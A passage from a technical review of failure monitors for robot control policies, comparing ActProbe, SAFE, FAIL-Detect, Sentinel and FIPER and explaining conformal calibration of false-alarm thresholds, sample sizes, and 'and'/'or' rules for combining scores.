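| Policy and simulator | SAFE-LSTM, seen → unseen tasks | SAFE-MLP, seen → unseen tasks | ActProbe, seen → unseen tasks |
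|---|---|---|---|
| π0, tabletop | 0.782 → 0.592 | 0.773 → 0.589 | 0.801 → 0.714 |
| OpenVLA, tabletop | 0.757 → 0.559 | 0.809 → 0.679 | 0.763 → 0.738 |
| GR00T, kitchen | 0.709 → 0.613 | 0.742 → 0.615 | 0.774 → 0.763 |
| π0.5, kitchen | 0.749 → 0.731 | 0.737 → 0.710 | 0.700 → 0.738 |

ActProbe's score fell by an average of 0.02 from seen to unseen tasks, compared with 0.13 for SAFE-LSTM and 0.12 for SAFE-MLP. With π0.5, however, SAFE-LSTM beat ActProbe on seen tasks and nearly tied with it on unseen ones. ActProbe also scored higher on unseen tasks than on seen ones with π0.5, which suggests that the held-out tasks were easier to judge. The gap between seen and unseen scores therefore partly depends on which tasks the researchers held out.

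Two other results support the idea that action signals transfer better. A simple comparison of successive plans, with no trained network, scored almost the same on seen and unseen tasks with π0 (0.653 and 0.652) and GR00T (0.736 and 0.738). Adding the gripper's position and speed to ActProbe's inputs lowered its early ROC-AUC on unseen tasks from 0.730 to 0.626 with OpenVLA and from 0.733 to 0.689 with GR00T, but didn't change it with π0. The gripper's position depends on where the objects are, so including it may make the monitor too specific to particular tasks.

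Podolinsky and colleagues reached a less favourable result when they trained both monitors themselves. On their measure, where random alarms score at most about 20, the monitors had these scores on unseen tasks:

| Test | SAFE-LSTM | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, tabletop | 34.9 | 26.7 |
| GR00T, tabletop | 51.2 | 30.1 |
| GR00T, larger benchmark, new tasks | 40.4 | 22.7 |
| GR00T, larger benchmark, new combinations of familiar elements | 41.2 | 13.9 |
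| GR00T, larger benchmark, new skills | 30.1 | 13.6 |

ActProbe also scored only 12 to 20 on the training tasks of the larger benchmark, so poor generalisation can't be the whole explanation. The kind of failure may also contribute, because comparing plans tends to miss confident mistakes such as reaching for the wrong object, the most common failure in that benchmark.

The measures also differ. The first-quarter measure favours monitors that use elapsed time, since failed rollouts tend to last longer. Podolinsky and colleagues give no credit for alarms after the failure, which removes most of this advantage. They were promoting their own monitor, but they trained ActProbe with its published recipe.

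### The test on a real humanoid

*ActProbe* also claims transfer from simulation to a real robot. The researchers trained the monitor on rollouts of GR00T controlling a simulated arm, then applied it to recordings of GR00T controlling a Unitree G1-D, a two-armed humanoid. The robot had to pick up a yellow pear in 12 trials and a milk carton in another 12. A verdict counted as correct if the monitor raised an alarm on a failure or stayed silent on a success.

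| Monitor | Pear, correct of 12 | Milk carton, correct of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 6 | 5 |
| SAFE-MLP | 2 | 3 |
| Comparison of successive plans | 0 | 1 |
| Better of "always alarm" and "never alarm" | at least 6 | at least 6 |

The last row follows from arithmetic. If F of the 12 trials failed, "always alarm" is right F times and "never alarm" is right 12 − F times, so the better of these two rules is right at least 6 times. ActProbe could at best tie with the better rule on the pear, and it did worse than that rule on the milk carton. ActProbe beat the other monitors, but these results don't show that it could tell failures from successes on the real robot.

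The constant rule may have been right in many more than 6 trials. The plan comparison was wrong in all 12 pear trials. The simplest explanation is that all 12 had the same outcome and the monitor gave the opposite verdict each time. One of the constant rules would then have been right in all 12. *ActProbe* doesn't report how many trials succeeded, so readers can't check this.

The problem may be the threshold rather than the score. The researchers set the threshold entirely on simulated rollouts, and a shift in the scores on the real robot could have made it far too high or too low. An ROC-AUC for the real trials would help distinguish a bad threshold from a bad score, but the paper doesn't report one.

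### New task, new scene, new policy, new body

"Generalises" can refer to at least four different changes, and success with one says little about the others.

A new task may differ slightly or greatly from the training tasks. In tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, SAFE-LSTM scored about 40 on new tasks and on new combinations of familiar elements, but 30 on new skills. ActProbe is similarly limited because it uses the instruction. On coffee-making tasks, its early ROC-AUC was 0.823 with the correct instruction, 0.628 with none and 0.400 with one from an unrelated kind of task. An instruction unlike any in training could therefore make detection worse than having no instruction.

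A new scene keeps the task but changes the lighting, background or nearby objects. Rajaprakash and colleagues found that training in altered scenes helps, but they warn that the monitor may still do worse under changes the training didn't include.

A new policy is a particular problem for monitors that read internal features, because the same number can mean something different in another network, so Gu and colleagues trained separate monitors for two versions of the same VLA. Actions are easier to compare across policies, but *ActProbe*, trained on GR00T and applied to π0.5 in the same simulator, had an early ROC-AUC between 0.581 and 0.702 across six kinds of task, which is better than chance but weak.

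Even action signals depend on the policy's format. If a new policy outputs chunks twice as long with actions of the same size, ACM rises by a factor of √2, or 41%, even though the robot moves the same way. Training a policy further can also make a monitor out of date. When the researchers used ActProbe to cut short hopeless attempts while GR00T was learning a task, they retrained the monitor after every policy update. Meng and colleagues also had to retrain their fall monitor for a walking controller with a different gait.

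A new robot body changes the joints, the speeds and often the meaning of the actions. Gu and colleagues say they don't know how well SAFE would carry over to a new body, and ActProbe has been tested on one only in the 24 humanoid trials. Those trials also changed the task and the scene and moved from simulation to reality, so they can't show which change caused the errors.

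## Can the false-alarm rate be fixed in advance?

*ActProbe* sets its threshold by conformal calibration, which uses recorded successful rollouts to guarantee a limit on the false-alarm rate. The guarantee has a short proof and needs few rollouts, but it holds only if later rollouts are like the recorded ones. In the humanoid test, the recorded rollouts came from a simulator and the later ones from a real robot, so the guarantee didn't apply.

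### From successful rollouts to a threshold

Engineers finish training the monitor, let the robot complete the task n times, and record the highest failure score in each successful rollout. They also choose α, the highest false-alarm rate per rollout that they will accept. They sort the n highest scores from smallest to largest, and the threshold is number k in the list, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

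With 50 successes and an α of 10%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th smallest of the 50 scores. ActProbe uses the same formula with a default α of 15%.

To see why this works, suppose the robot completes the task once more under the same conditions. Add the new rollout's highest score to the list and sort all n + 1 scores. Nothing sets the new rollout apart from the others, so its score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places. To trigger an alarm, it must land above place k, and there are n + 1 − k such places. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most

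(n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α

because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). In the example, the chance is 5/51, or 9.8%. The proof covers the whole rollout, since the score passes the threshold at some step exactly when its highest value does. Successive scores within a rollout can be as dependent as they like. The rollouts themselves must be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable.

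The "+ 1" in the formula matters when n is small. Without it, 20 successes and an α of 5% would put the threshold at the 19th smallest score, which 95% of the scores don't exceed. Two of the 21 places where a new score could fall lie above that threshold, so the false-alarm rate could be 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a monitor that tracks the objects in a scene, leaves out the correction and so describes its error level as approximate. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) averages the thresholds from 32 random splits of its data and states a guaranteed rate, but the proof above doesn't cover an average of thresholds.

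The monitor must also treat recorded and new rollouts alike. Römer and colleagues trained one of their scores on the same successful rollouts they used for calibration. They acknowledge that the proof strictly requires separate sets, but found that using one set for both worked well. A network usually gives lower novelty scores to data it has already seen, so using one set tends to make the threshold too low.

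### How many rollouts it takes

A new successful rollout has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring higher than all n recorded ones, so without assumptions about unobserved scores, no finite threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/(n + 1). With ten rollouts, the lowest rate a threshold can guarantee is 9.1%. Römer and colleagues calibrated their real-robot monitors on ten successes and averaged the results over target rates from 1% to 10%, so only the 10% target could have had a guarantee.

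The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. They collect only one, and it may happen to contain unusually low scores. With 19 rollouts and the threshold at the highest score, the average false-alarm rate is 5%. But the rate for a single set has a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of exceeding 5% and a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) of exceeding 10%.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stronger guarantee, in which the false-alarm rate stays below α with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data. This requires independent rollouts from the same distribution. If the threshold is the highest score, it also requires (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. The table's last column uses δ = 5%.

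| Highest acceptable rate per rollout | Successes needed, on average over calibration sets | Successes needed, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

All these rates are per rollout. If an arm starts a new ten-second rollout as soon as it finishes the last, it completes 360 an hour, and a 5% rate gives an average of 18 false alarms an hour. To guarantee an average of at most one an hour, engineers need a rate of 1/360 and therefore 359 successful rollouts, which take about an hour to record. To guarantee an average of at most one a week, they need about a week of recorded successes. Engineers can't apply the method to a patrolling drone by cutting its flight into ten-second pieces, because neighbouring pieces resemble each other more than pieces from different days do.

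### Thresholds that change during the rollout

A constant threshold has to be high enough for the part of the task where normal scores are highest. Suppose a monitor's score normally reaches 8 while the gripper closes on a mug and stays near 2 while the arm carries it to a shelf. A threshold of 9 would miss a slip that raises the score to 6 while the arm is carrying the mug.

A time-varying band avoids this by measuring each score against what is normal at that point in the rollout. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, developed the method for curves in general. For a monitor, engineers split the successful rollouts into two groups. From the first group they compute the mean score μ(t) at each time t and a typical spread s(t). For each rollout in the second group, they find the largest value of

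(score at time t − μ(t)) / s(t)

over the whole rollout. They then choose h from these largest values in the same way as the constant threshold, and set the threshold at time t to μ(t) + h·s(t). The proof still works, because each rollout again contributes one number and the second group had no part in setting μ and s. However, only the second group counts towards n.

A simpler method sets a separate 95% threshold at each time step, but this limits false alarms to 5% per step, not per rollout. If a rollout had 20 independent stretches, the false-alarm rate per rollout would be 64%. Dividing the 5% among 200 steps would restore the 5% limit per rollout, but each step would then be limited to 0.025%, and setting a threshold that strict takes 3,999 successful rollouts instead of 19. Römer and colleagues note that their own step-by-step threshold has no guarantee, although it gave them their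 best results.

### FAIL-Detect

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, combine such a band with scores learned only from successes. Their method, FAIL-Detect, works with any score, and they compared several. The one that did best overall, logpZO, uses a network that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise centred on zero. If o is a new observation and f(o) is the change that the network predicts, the score is

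‖o + f(o)‖²

This score is the squared distance from the centre of the noise. Familiar observations land near the centre and unfamiliar ones tend to land further out. Like other novelty scores, it can also rise when an observation is new but harmless.

Xu and colleagues tested the scores on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square nut on a peg, and on two tasks for a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. In half the simulated tests, the camera moved up 10 cm during the rollout. The best score in each test averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robot. An operator would have to choose one score in advance, so these figures are somewhat optimistic for any single score. logpZO was among the three most accurate scores in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons and among the three fastest to raise an alarm in seven of eight.

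logpZO was also much quicker to compute than Agia's comparison of successive plans, which samples 256 action chunks at each step. In two of the simulated tasks, logpZO took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step and the plan comparison took 1.45 seconds. Xu and colleagues therefore left the plan comparison out of the real-robot tests.

To measure what the band itself contributes, they applied the plan comparison with its original constant threshold and then with a band:

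| Simulated task | Average length of a success, in steps | Weighted accuracy, constant → band | Average alarm time in steps, constant → band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on peg | 151 | 0.38 → 0.76 | 352 → 119 |
| Nut on peg, camera moved | 195 | 0.63 → 0.64 | 373 → 118 |
| Passing a hammer between arms | 469 | 0.43 → 0.45 | 655 → 313 |
| Passing a hammer, camera moved | 484 | 0.72 → 0.46 | 638 → 241 |
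| Assembling a tool frame | 480 | 0.26 → 0.37 | 662 → 295 |
| Assembling a frame, camera moved | 505 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 675 → 304 |
| Can into bin | 116 | 0.31 → 0.22 | 384 → 306 |
| Can into bin, camera moved | 116 | 0.26 → 0.05 | 386 → 208 |

The band raised the alarm earlier in all eight tests and improved accuracy in five. With the constant threshold, the average alarm came after a successful attempt would have finished in every test. This is partly because the plan comparison's score accumulates, so a constant threshold has to exceed the total a normal rollout reaches by its end. The band would probably help less with a score that doesn't accumulate.

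The accuracy of 0.05 in the last row is hard to interpret because the paper's formula and its description of the measure conflict. The formula multiplies the detection rate by the share of rollouts that succeed, which would mean that the band version missed at least 94% of the failures. But the paper also describes the measure as reflecting the true mix of successes and failures. That would require the opposite weights, and would mean that the band version raised false alarms on at least 94% of the successes.

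Xu and colleagues set α at 5% throughout. In simulation they had between 70 and 693 successes for setting the width of each band, well above the 19 needed for a 5% guarantee. On the real robot they had 12 to 23, and five of the eight bands used fewer than 19. The smallest set, with 12 successes, could guarantee 7.7% at best. Changing α between 1% and 10% had little effect on the real robot because, with so few successes, most of the stricter targets lead to the same threshold, at or near the highest recorded value.

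### An average over easy and hard cases

A monitor can meet a 5% guarantee overall and still have a much higher false-alarm rate in some conditions. If a robot does 80% of its work in a bright kitchen with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 20% in a dim one with a rate of 21%, the overall rate is exactly 5%. Engineers can calibrate separately for each kitchen, but they need at least 19 successes in each to guarantee 5%. They can't calibrate separately for every possible light level. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that a guarantee for each individual condition is impossible when conditions vary continuously and nothing is known about their distribution.

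The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. If a monitor's score were a random number unrelated to the robot, calibration would still hold the false-alarm rate at 5%, but the monitor would detect only about 5% of failures.

### Limiting missed failures instead

The same proof can limit missed failures if engineers calibrate on failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, did this for a system that warns drivers when another car will come too close. A model forecasts where nearby cars will go, and the system computes a safety score from the predicted distances. A low score means danger. Luo and colleagues collected situations that became unsafe and set the threshold so that a new unsafe situation would score below it with probability at least 1 − ε.

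Their procedure needs at least 20 unsafe examples for a 5% limit on misses, and they recommend about 30. If a robot fails once in 100 attempts, collecting 30 failures takes about 3,000 rollouts. With too few failures, the monitor has to raise an alarm almost every time. Luo and colleagues prove that any method that uses only the order of the scores has a false-alarm rate of at least

1 − (n + 1)ε

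where n is the number of recorded failures. Ten failures and a 1% limit on misses give a false-alarm rate of at least 89%.

With 50 to 70 unsafe examples from one driving dataset, the miss rate stayed within the limit and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. In a second test, on simulated robot grasps, the false-alarm rate was 11% with a 5% limit on misses and 4% with a 10% limit. When Luo and colleagues replaced the grasp score with random numbers, the miss rate still met the limit, but the monitor raised false alarms on 90 to 95% of good grasps. A bad score therefore causes missed failures when engineers calibrate on successes, and false alarms when they calibrate on failures.

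The limit on misses applies to each unsafe situation separately, and several misses may occur together. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver who faces at most one collision but more to a company with a large fleet. They report that the miss rate varied little between random splits of a driving dataset. With a target of 6%, the variance was 0.0014, a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. That is large relative to the target, but chance alone would produce most of it in a test set with about 50 unsafe situations.

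Engineers who have examples of both successes and failures can try to limit both false alarms and misses. Calibrating on successes gives the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms rare enough, and calibrating on failures gives the highest one that keeps misses rare enough. If the first is above the second, no single threshold satisfies both limits, and the monitor needs a better score. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) calibrates one band on successes and another on failures, then uses them to sort rollouts. A rollout that fits only the success band counts as a success, one that fits only the failure band as a known failure, and one that fits neither as an anomaly. This sorting works only to the extent that successes and known failures have different scores.

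Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, take a different approach that covers the training of the monitor as well as its threshold. They train a distribution over neural networks and draw one at random for each new environment. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data,

true error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

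where N is the number of training environments and KL measures how far training moved the distribution from one chosen beforehand. The square root is a safety margin. With a δ of 1% and KL at zero, its lowest possible value, the margin is 19 percentage points for 100 environments and 2 points for 10,000. For this reason the method needs thousands of rollouts, including many failures.

Total error, like plain accuracy, can be misleading when failures are rare. In a simple example by Farid and colleagues, 12.5% of cases are failures, and the predictor with the fewest errors never warns. They therefore derive separate limits for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and let the user choose how much weight to give each during training.

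They tested the method on a drone that flies among obstacles and needs half a second to stop. They used 10,000 simulated environments to choose the starting distribution and another 10,000 to train the monitor and compute the limit. In the easier setting, the drone crashed in 25% of simulated flights. The guaranteed limit on the monitor's total error was 12.8%, and its actual error in simulation was 10.1%. In 30 flights with the real drone, across two settings, the monitor caught all 11 failures and raised false alarms on three of the 19 successes. With 11 failures, the true miss rate could still be as high as 24% (the upper 95% limit).

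In a second test, a real arm picked up mugs. For one of its three policies, the monitor was wrong in 4 of 30 trials, or 13.3%, slightly above the guaranteed maximum of 13.0%. This could be chance, but the guarantee came from simulated mugs and didn't strictly apply to real ones.

Luo and colleagues compare their 1/ε sample size with the 1/ε² of standard guarantees that hold with high probability. By their formula for the standard guarantees, limiting misses to 5% with 95% confidence would take about 600 failures. The comparison overstates the difference for a monitor whose score is already fixed. If engineers set the threshold so that every recorded failure triggers an alarm, the calculation in the sample-size table also applies to failures, and 59 independent failures are enough.

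### Recalibrating after a change

All of these guarantees can fail when conditions change. Suppose the highest scores of successful rollouts follow a bell curve, with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. If glare in a new kitchen raises those scores by one standard deviation, the rate becomes 26%. The robot and its operators can change too. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators behave.

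Xu and colleagues saw this on their real robot when the towel started out crumpled or had a new colour. With bands calibrated under the usual conditions, most monitors flagged far too many successful rollouts, and some flagged nearly all. They note that the robot was often slow or jerky even when it succeeded, so some of these alarms may have been warranted. Performance improved when they calibrated new bands on successes from the changed setting. But a robot usually succeeds less often in an unfamiliar setting, so these successes take longer to collect. One policy succeeded in 45% of tests with the new towel, and at that rate 19 successes would take about 42 attempts.

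Rajaprakash and colleagues used altered scenes and instructions to prepare their monitor for such changes, and they also tested recalibration and retraining separately. On the real arm, recalibration alone raised the average F1 only from 0.41 to 0.45 with the policy π0 and left it at 0.75 with π0-FAST. Retraining the monitor on altered rollouts, with the old calibration, raised F1 to 0.58 and 0.81, respectively. Moving the threshold can correct a general rise in the scores but can't help when successes and failures no longer have different scores. Rajaprakash and colleagues don't assume that their altered rollouts are exchangeable with later ones, so their thresholds carry no guarantee for a new setting.

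If engineers know that a change can raise a successful rollout's highest score by at most d, raising the threshold by d preserves the guarantee that the false-alarm rate stays within α. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* applies this principle to groups of agents that adjust their safety margins, since each adjustment changes the agents' behavior and therefore their scores. Engineers have no such limit for a new kitchen, and even when they have one, a monitor with a higher threshold raises alarms later and misses more failures.

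## Does it help to gather evidence over time or combine signals?

If the scores of failed and successful rollouts overlap, moving the alarm threshold only trades false alarms for missed failures, or the reverse. A monitor can sometimes separate the rollouts better by adding up its score over several steps or by using two scores that respond to different things. Adding up scores means waiting for more steps, and the effect of a second score depends on whether either score can trigger the alarm or both must agree.

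### Sentinel: an alarm from either monitor

Agia, Sinha and colleagues introduced Sentinel in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024). It combines the plan comparison and the vision-language model in Agia's dissertation. The plan comparison is used to catch erratic behaviour before the robot knocks things over, and the vision-language model to catch less urgent failures, such as getting stuck. They queried the vision-language model, GPT-4o, only twice per rollout, and it took an average of 14 seconds to answer.

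One of the distances that Sentinel uses to compare two batches of plans is the maximum mean discrepancy. It first gives every pair of plans x and y a similarity of exp(−‖x − y‖²/β), which is 1 for identical plans and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant β sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The discrepancy is then

(average similarity within the old batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

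Suppose every plan goes either left or right of a kettle, and plans on the same side are nearly identical. If both batches split evenly, the result is ½ + ½ − 2 × ½ = 0. If all the old plans go left and all the new ones go right, it is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. If the old plans split evenly and the new ones all go left, it is ½ + 1 − 2 × ½ = ½. This last case occurs when a healthy policy settles on one path, so successful rollouts also build up a score, and the threshold has to allow for it.

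Sentinel stops the robot if either the plan comparison or the vision-language model raises an alarm. In the simulated tests where the plan comparison alone caught only 44% of failures, the two monitors together caught 93%, and the false-alarm rate rose by about 7 percentage points. On the real chair-pushing robot, the plan comparison caught eight of ten failures, the vision-language model caught nine, and the two together caught all ten, with only one false alarm in ten successful runs.

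The second monitor, the vision-language model, helped less in a simulated task where two robots closed a box and most failures were erratic. The plan comparison alone caught 99% of failures, with false alarms on 6% of successes. Adding the vision-language model raised detection to 100% and false alarms to 13%, and plain accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. The model alone had false alarms on 9% of successes. If the two monitors' false alarms were independent, they would together affect 1 − 0.94 × 0.91 = 14% of successes, close to the observed 13%.

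An "or" rule, which raises an alarm when either monitor does, has at least as many false alarms as the monitor with more of them, and at most the sum of both. An "and" rule, which requires both alarms, has at most as many false alarms as the monitor with fewer, but it also catches no more failures than the less sensitive monitor. Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of failures and raise false alarms on 20% of successes, and their errors are unrelated. "Or" then catches 99% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 36%, while "and" catches 81% with a rate of 4%. "Or" therefore suits monitors that detect different failures and rarely raise false alarms, while "and" suits monitors that respond to the same failures but to different harmless events.

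The rule for combining monitors also affects the false-alarm limit. Suppose conformal calibration limits each of two monitors to a 5% false-alarm rate. An "and" rule, which raises an alarm only when both monitors do, keeps the 5% limit, while an "or" rule, which needs only one, guarantees just 10%. Engineers can restore the 5% limit by calibrating each monitor to 2.5%, but this takes at least 39 successful rollouts instead of 19. Agia and colleagues warn that "or" may increase false alarms, and Agia's dissertation, two years later, still lists better ways of combining monitors as future work.

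### FIPER: an alarm only when both scores are high

FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its policy's actions are uncertain at the same time.

FIPER measures novelty by random network distillation, which uses two neural networks. The first, g, has random weights that never change. The second, f, learns to reproduce g's outputs on observations from successful rollouts. The novelty score of an observation o is

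‖f(o) − g(o)‖

Because g's outputs are arbitrary, f can match them only near its training examples, and its error usually grows elsewhere. Both networks take the policy's own summary of the camera images as input. This worked much better than using raw images, probably because the summary leaves out details that don't matter to the policy.

For the uncertainty score, FIPER samples a batch of action chunks, between 30 and 256 depending on the task. For each future time step in the chunk, it sorts the planned gripper positions into cells of a fixed size and computes the entropy

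−Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the sampled positions in each cell. The score is the sum of these entropies over the chunk.

For example, suppose 16 of 32 sampled plans put the gripper 10 cm to the left of a kettle and 16 put it 10 cm to the right. They fill two cells equally, so the entropy is 1 bit and the standard deviation is 10 cm. If the 32 positions were instead spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, each 2 cm wide, the entropy would be 3 bits and the standard deviation less than 5 cm. The clear choice between two paths is therefore the more uncertain case by standard deviation but the less uncertain one by entropy.

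FIPER adds up its scores for scene unfamiliarity and action entropy over a sliding window of recent steps, and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. It can therefore miss failures that raise only one score. A policy that confidently puts the mug in the sink has low entropy, so FIPER raises no alarm however strange the scene is. It also raises no alarm if the policy is uncertain in a scene that looks ordinary.

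### Results on five tasks

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. In simulation, an arm pushed blocks into boxes of the same colour, another placed a block on a target area, and a simple agent pushed a T-shaped object into position. On real robots, an arm folded a rope into a pretzel and a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. To cause more failures, the researchers altered the conditions in many tests, for example by changing the size of the blocks or twisting the rope. They calibrated FIPER on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

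Averaged over the five tasks, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 0.78 and a normalised detection time of 0.30. The most accurate older monitor was logpZO, the novelty score from FAIL-Detect, with an accuracy of 0.69 and a detection time of 0.35. Comparing FIPER with its own entropy score shows the gain from combining signals more clearly. Alone, the entropy score had an average accuracy of 0.74 and raised alarms slightly earlier, at 0.25.

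| Task | Test rollouts | Accuracy, entropy alone | Accuracy, FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 400 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Placing a block | 800 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T | 300 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope (real) | 20 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 20 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

Four fifths of the average gain comes from the chair task, where adding the novelty score cut the false-alarm rate from 40% to 7%, or about three fewer false alarms in ten successful rollouts. In the 1,500 simulated rollouts, adding it changed the accuracy by at most 0.01. The novelty score may have exceeded its threshold so often in simulation that nearly every alarm depended on the entropy score.

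### "And" compared with "or"

The most useful evidence comes from Römer and colleagues, who tested both rules with a constant conformal threshold, a conformal band and their step-by-step ("pointwise") threshold, which has no guarantee. FIPER's main results use the "and" rule with the pointwise threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
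| And | pointwise | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |
| And | band | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| And | constant | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
| Or | pointwise | 100% | 5% | 0.02 |
| Or | band | 98% | 18% | 0.08 |
| Or | constant | 93% | 43% | 0.20 |

"Or" with the pointwise threshold is almost the same as a monitor that always raises an alarm at the start, so it is fairer to compare the two rules at settings that catch a similar share of failures. "And" with the pointwise threshold caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms on 35% of successes, while "or" with the constant threshold caught 93% and raised false alarms on 57%. The alarms from "and" came later by a tenth of the maximum rollout length, which is 12 steps on the block-placing task.

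"And" still caught most failures even though it requires both signals, which supports the idea that failures on these tasks usually involve both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions. But a false-alarm rate of 35% is high. If a robot failed once in twenty attempts, this setting would give about seven false alarms for each true one. Römer and colleagues suggest "or" for work where a failure could injure someone or break something expensive.

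### One step, a window or the whole rollout

A score from a single step responds fastest, but one blurred image can trigger a false alarm. Adding up scores over time reduces the effect of any one bad score. Sentinel does this with a running total, but its delay in raising an alarm depends on when the trouble begins.

Suppose a plan-comparison score is normally 1 per step, successful rollouts last about 30 steps, and an alarm goes off when the running total passes 35. If a problem raises the score to 3 per step, the alarm takes nine steps when the problem starts after step 10, but four when it starts after step 25. A sum over only the last five steps, with a threshold of 8, would trigger an alarm in two steps in both cases. The running total also passes 35 by step 36 in any rollout that lasts that long, even if the score stays at 1.

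Römer and colleagues compared single steps, a window and running totals. With single steps and the pointwise threshold, most successful rollouts triggered false alarms, and the alarms came only slightly earlier than with a window. Running totals sometimes improved accuracy, especially on tasks where failures lasted much longer than successes, but their alarms came much later.

The main results are a less clear test of windows, because some of the windows were longer than the tasks. FIPER's best configuration used a window of 25 steps for one score and 50 for the other. The chair task lasts at most 22 steps, so both scores were running totals over the rollout so far. The T-pushing task lasts at most 38 steps, so the score with the 50-step window was also a running total. In these cases, FIPER differs from Sentinel mainly in its threshold, which compares each total with the totals of successful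 rollouts at the same step.

### What a clock can achieve

Li and colleagues measured how much a monitor can gain from duration alone. They replaced the failure score with a clock that counts steps and uses no sensor data, then calibrated it like any other score. Under Sentinel's rule, the clock raises an alarm once a rollout has lasted longer than 95% of the successful calibration rollouts.

On ten versions of the T-pushing task, this clock had a balanced accuracy between 0.89 and 1.00, and the plan comparisons ranged from 0.57 to 1.00. On the real chair task, the clock scored 0.90, the plan comparisons 0.75 to 0.85, and GPT-4o 0.95. Duration may also explain why the two teams got different results for the same plan comparison on T-pushing. Agia and colleagues used a running total and reported a balanced accuracy above 0.90, while Römer and colleagues used a 15-step window on the same rollouts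 and got 0.71.

The clock also did well against FIPER. In the table, timestep-wise accuracy gives less credit for later alarms, and the baseline for every column is 0.5.

| Task | Balanced accuracy, FIPER / clock | Timestep-wise accuracy, FIPER / clock | FIPER's balanced accuracy a quarter of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Placing a block | 0.73 / 0.50 | 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.60 |
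| Pushing a T | 0.71 / 0.97 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Folding a rope | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.68 / 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.83 | too few rollouts |

The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks, but its alarms came late, so it did not beat FIPER's timestep-wise accuracy on any task. FIPER averaged 0.65 on that measure and the clock averaged 0.57. Three of the four older monitors in the comparison by Römer and colleagues scored 0.56 or 0.57, no better than the clock.

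For the last column, Li and colleagues counted only rollouts still running at a quarter of the maximum length and only alarms raised by then, so a monitor that used only elapsed time would score exactly 0.5. FIPER beat chance on the block-sorting and block-placing tasks, but not clearly on the task of pushing the T. On the two block tasks, its novelty score alone did at least as well (0.575 and 0.650), so requiring both signals brought no measurable benefit that early. Some failures also give no early sign. For example, a twisted rope looks normal in the first camera image and springs out of place only after the arm has laid down one end.

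Li and colleagues ran 816 new simulated rollouts with the VLA GR00T to confirm that the clock's success comes from how rollouts end. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when all rollouts had the same length and 0.965 when successful ones stopped as soon as the robot completed the task.

Li and colleagues also checked how much FIPER gained from having its windows and threshold type chosen on the test rollouts. When they chose these settings on one half of the rollouts and tested on the other, its timestep-wise accuracy fell by an average of 0.04. FIPER had led logpZO by 0.05, though logpZO's settings were chosen in the same way.

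### More false alarms than the target

Römer and colleagues averaged their results over target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, so the average target was 5.5%. The two conformal thresholds should have kept the false-alarm rate of "and" within these targets, but it averaged 13% with the constant threshold and 16% with the band. The researchers attribute the excess to the altered test conditions, which the conformal guarantee doesn't cover.

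Their success rates make this explanation plausible. Averaged over the five tasks, about three quarters of the successful test rollouts came from altered conditions. If the ordinary successes had a false-alarm rate of 5.5%, a rate of only 16% to 20% among the altered ones would produce the observed totals. Römer and colleagues don't report the two groups separately, so readers can't check this.

Altered conditions can't account for all the false alarms from the novelty score used alone. With a constant conformal threshold, it raised false alarms on 69% of successes in the T-pushing task, or about 71 of 103. Only about 43 of the 103 successes came from altered conditions. Even if all 43 triggered alarms, so did about 28 of the 60 ordinary successes, nearly half, when the target was at most 10%. The likely cause is using the same rollouts for training and calibration. This doesn't always do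 so much harm, since Römer and colleagues also fitted logpZO to its calibration rollouts, and it raised false alarms on only 7% of successes in this task.

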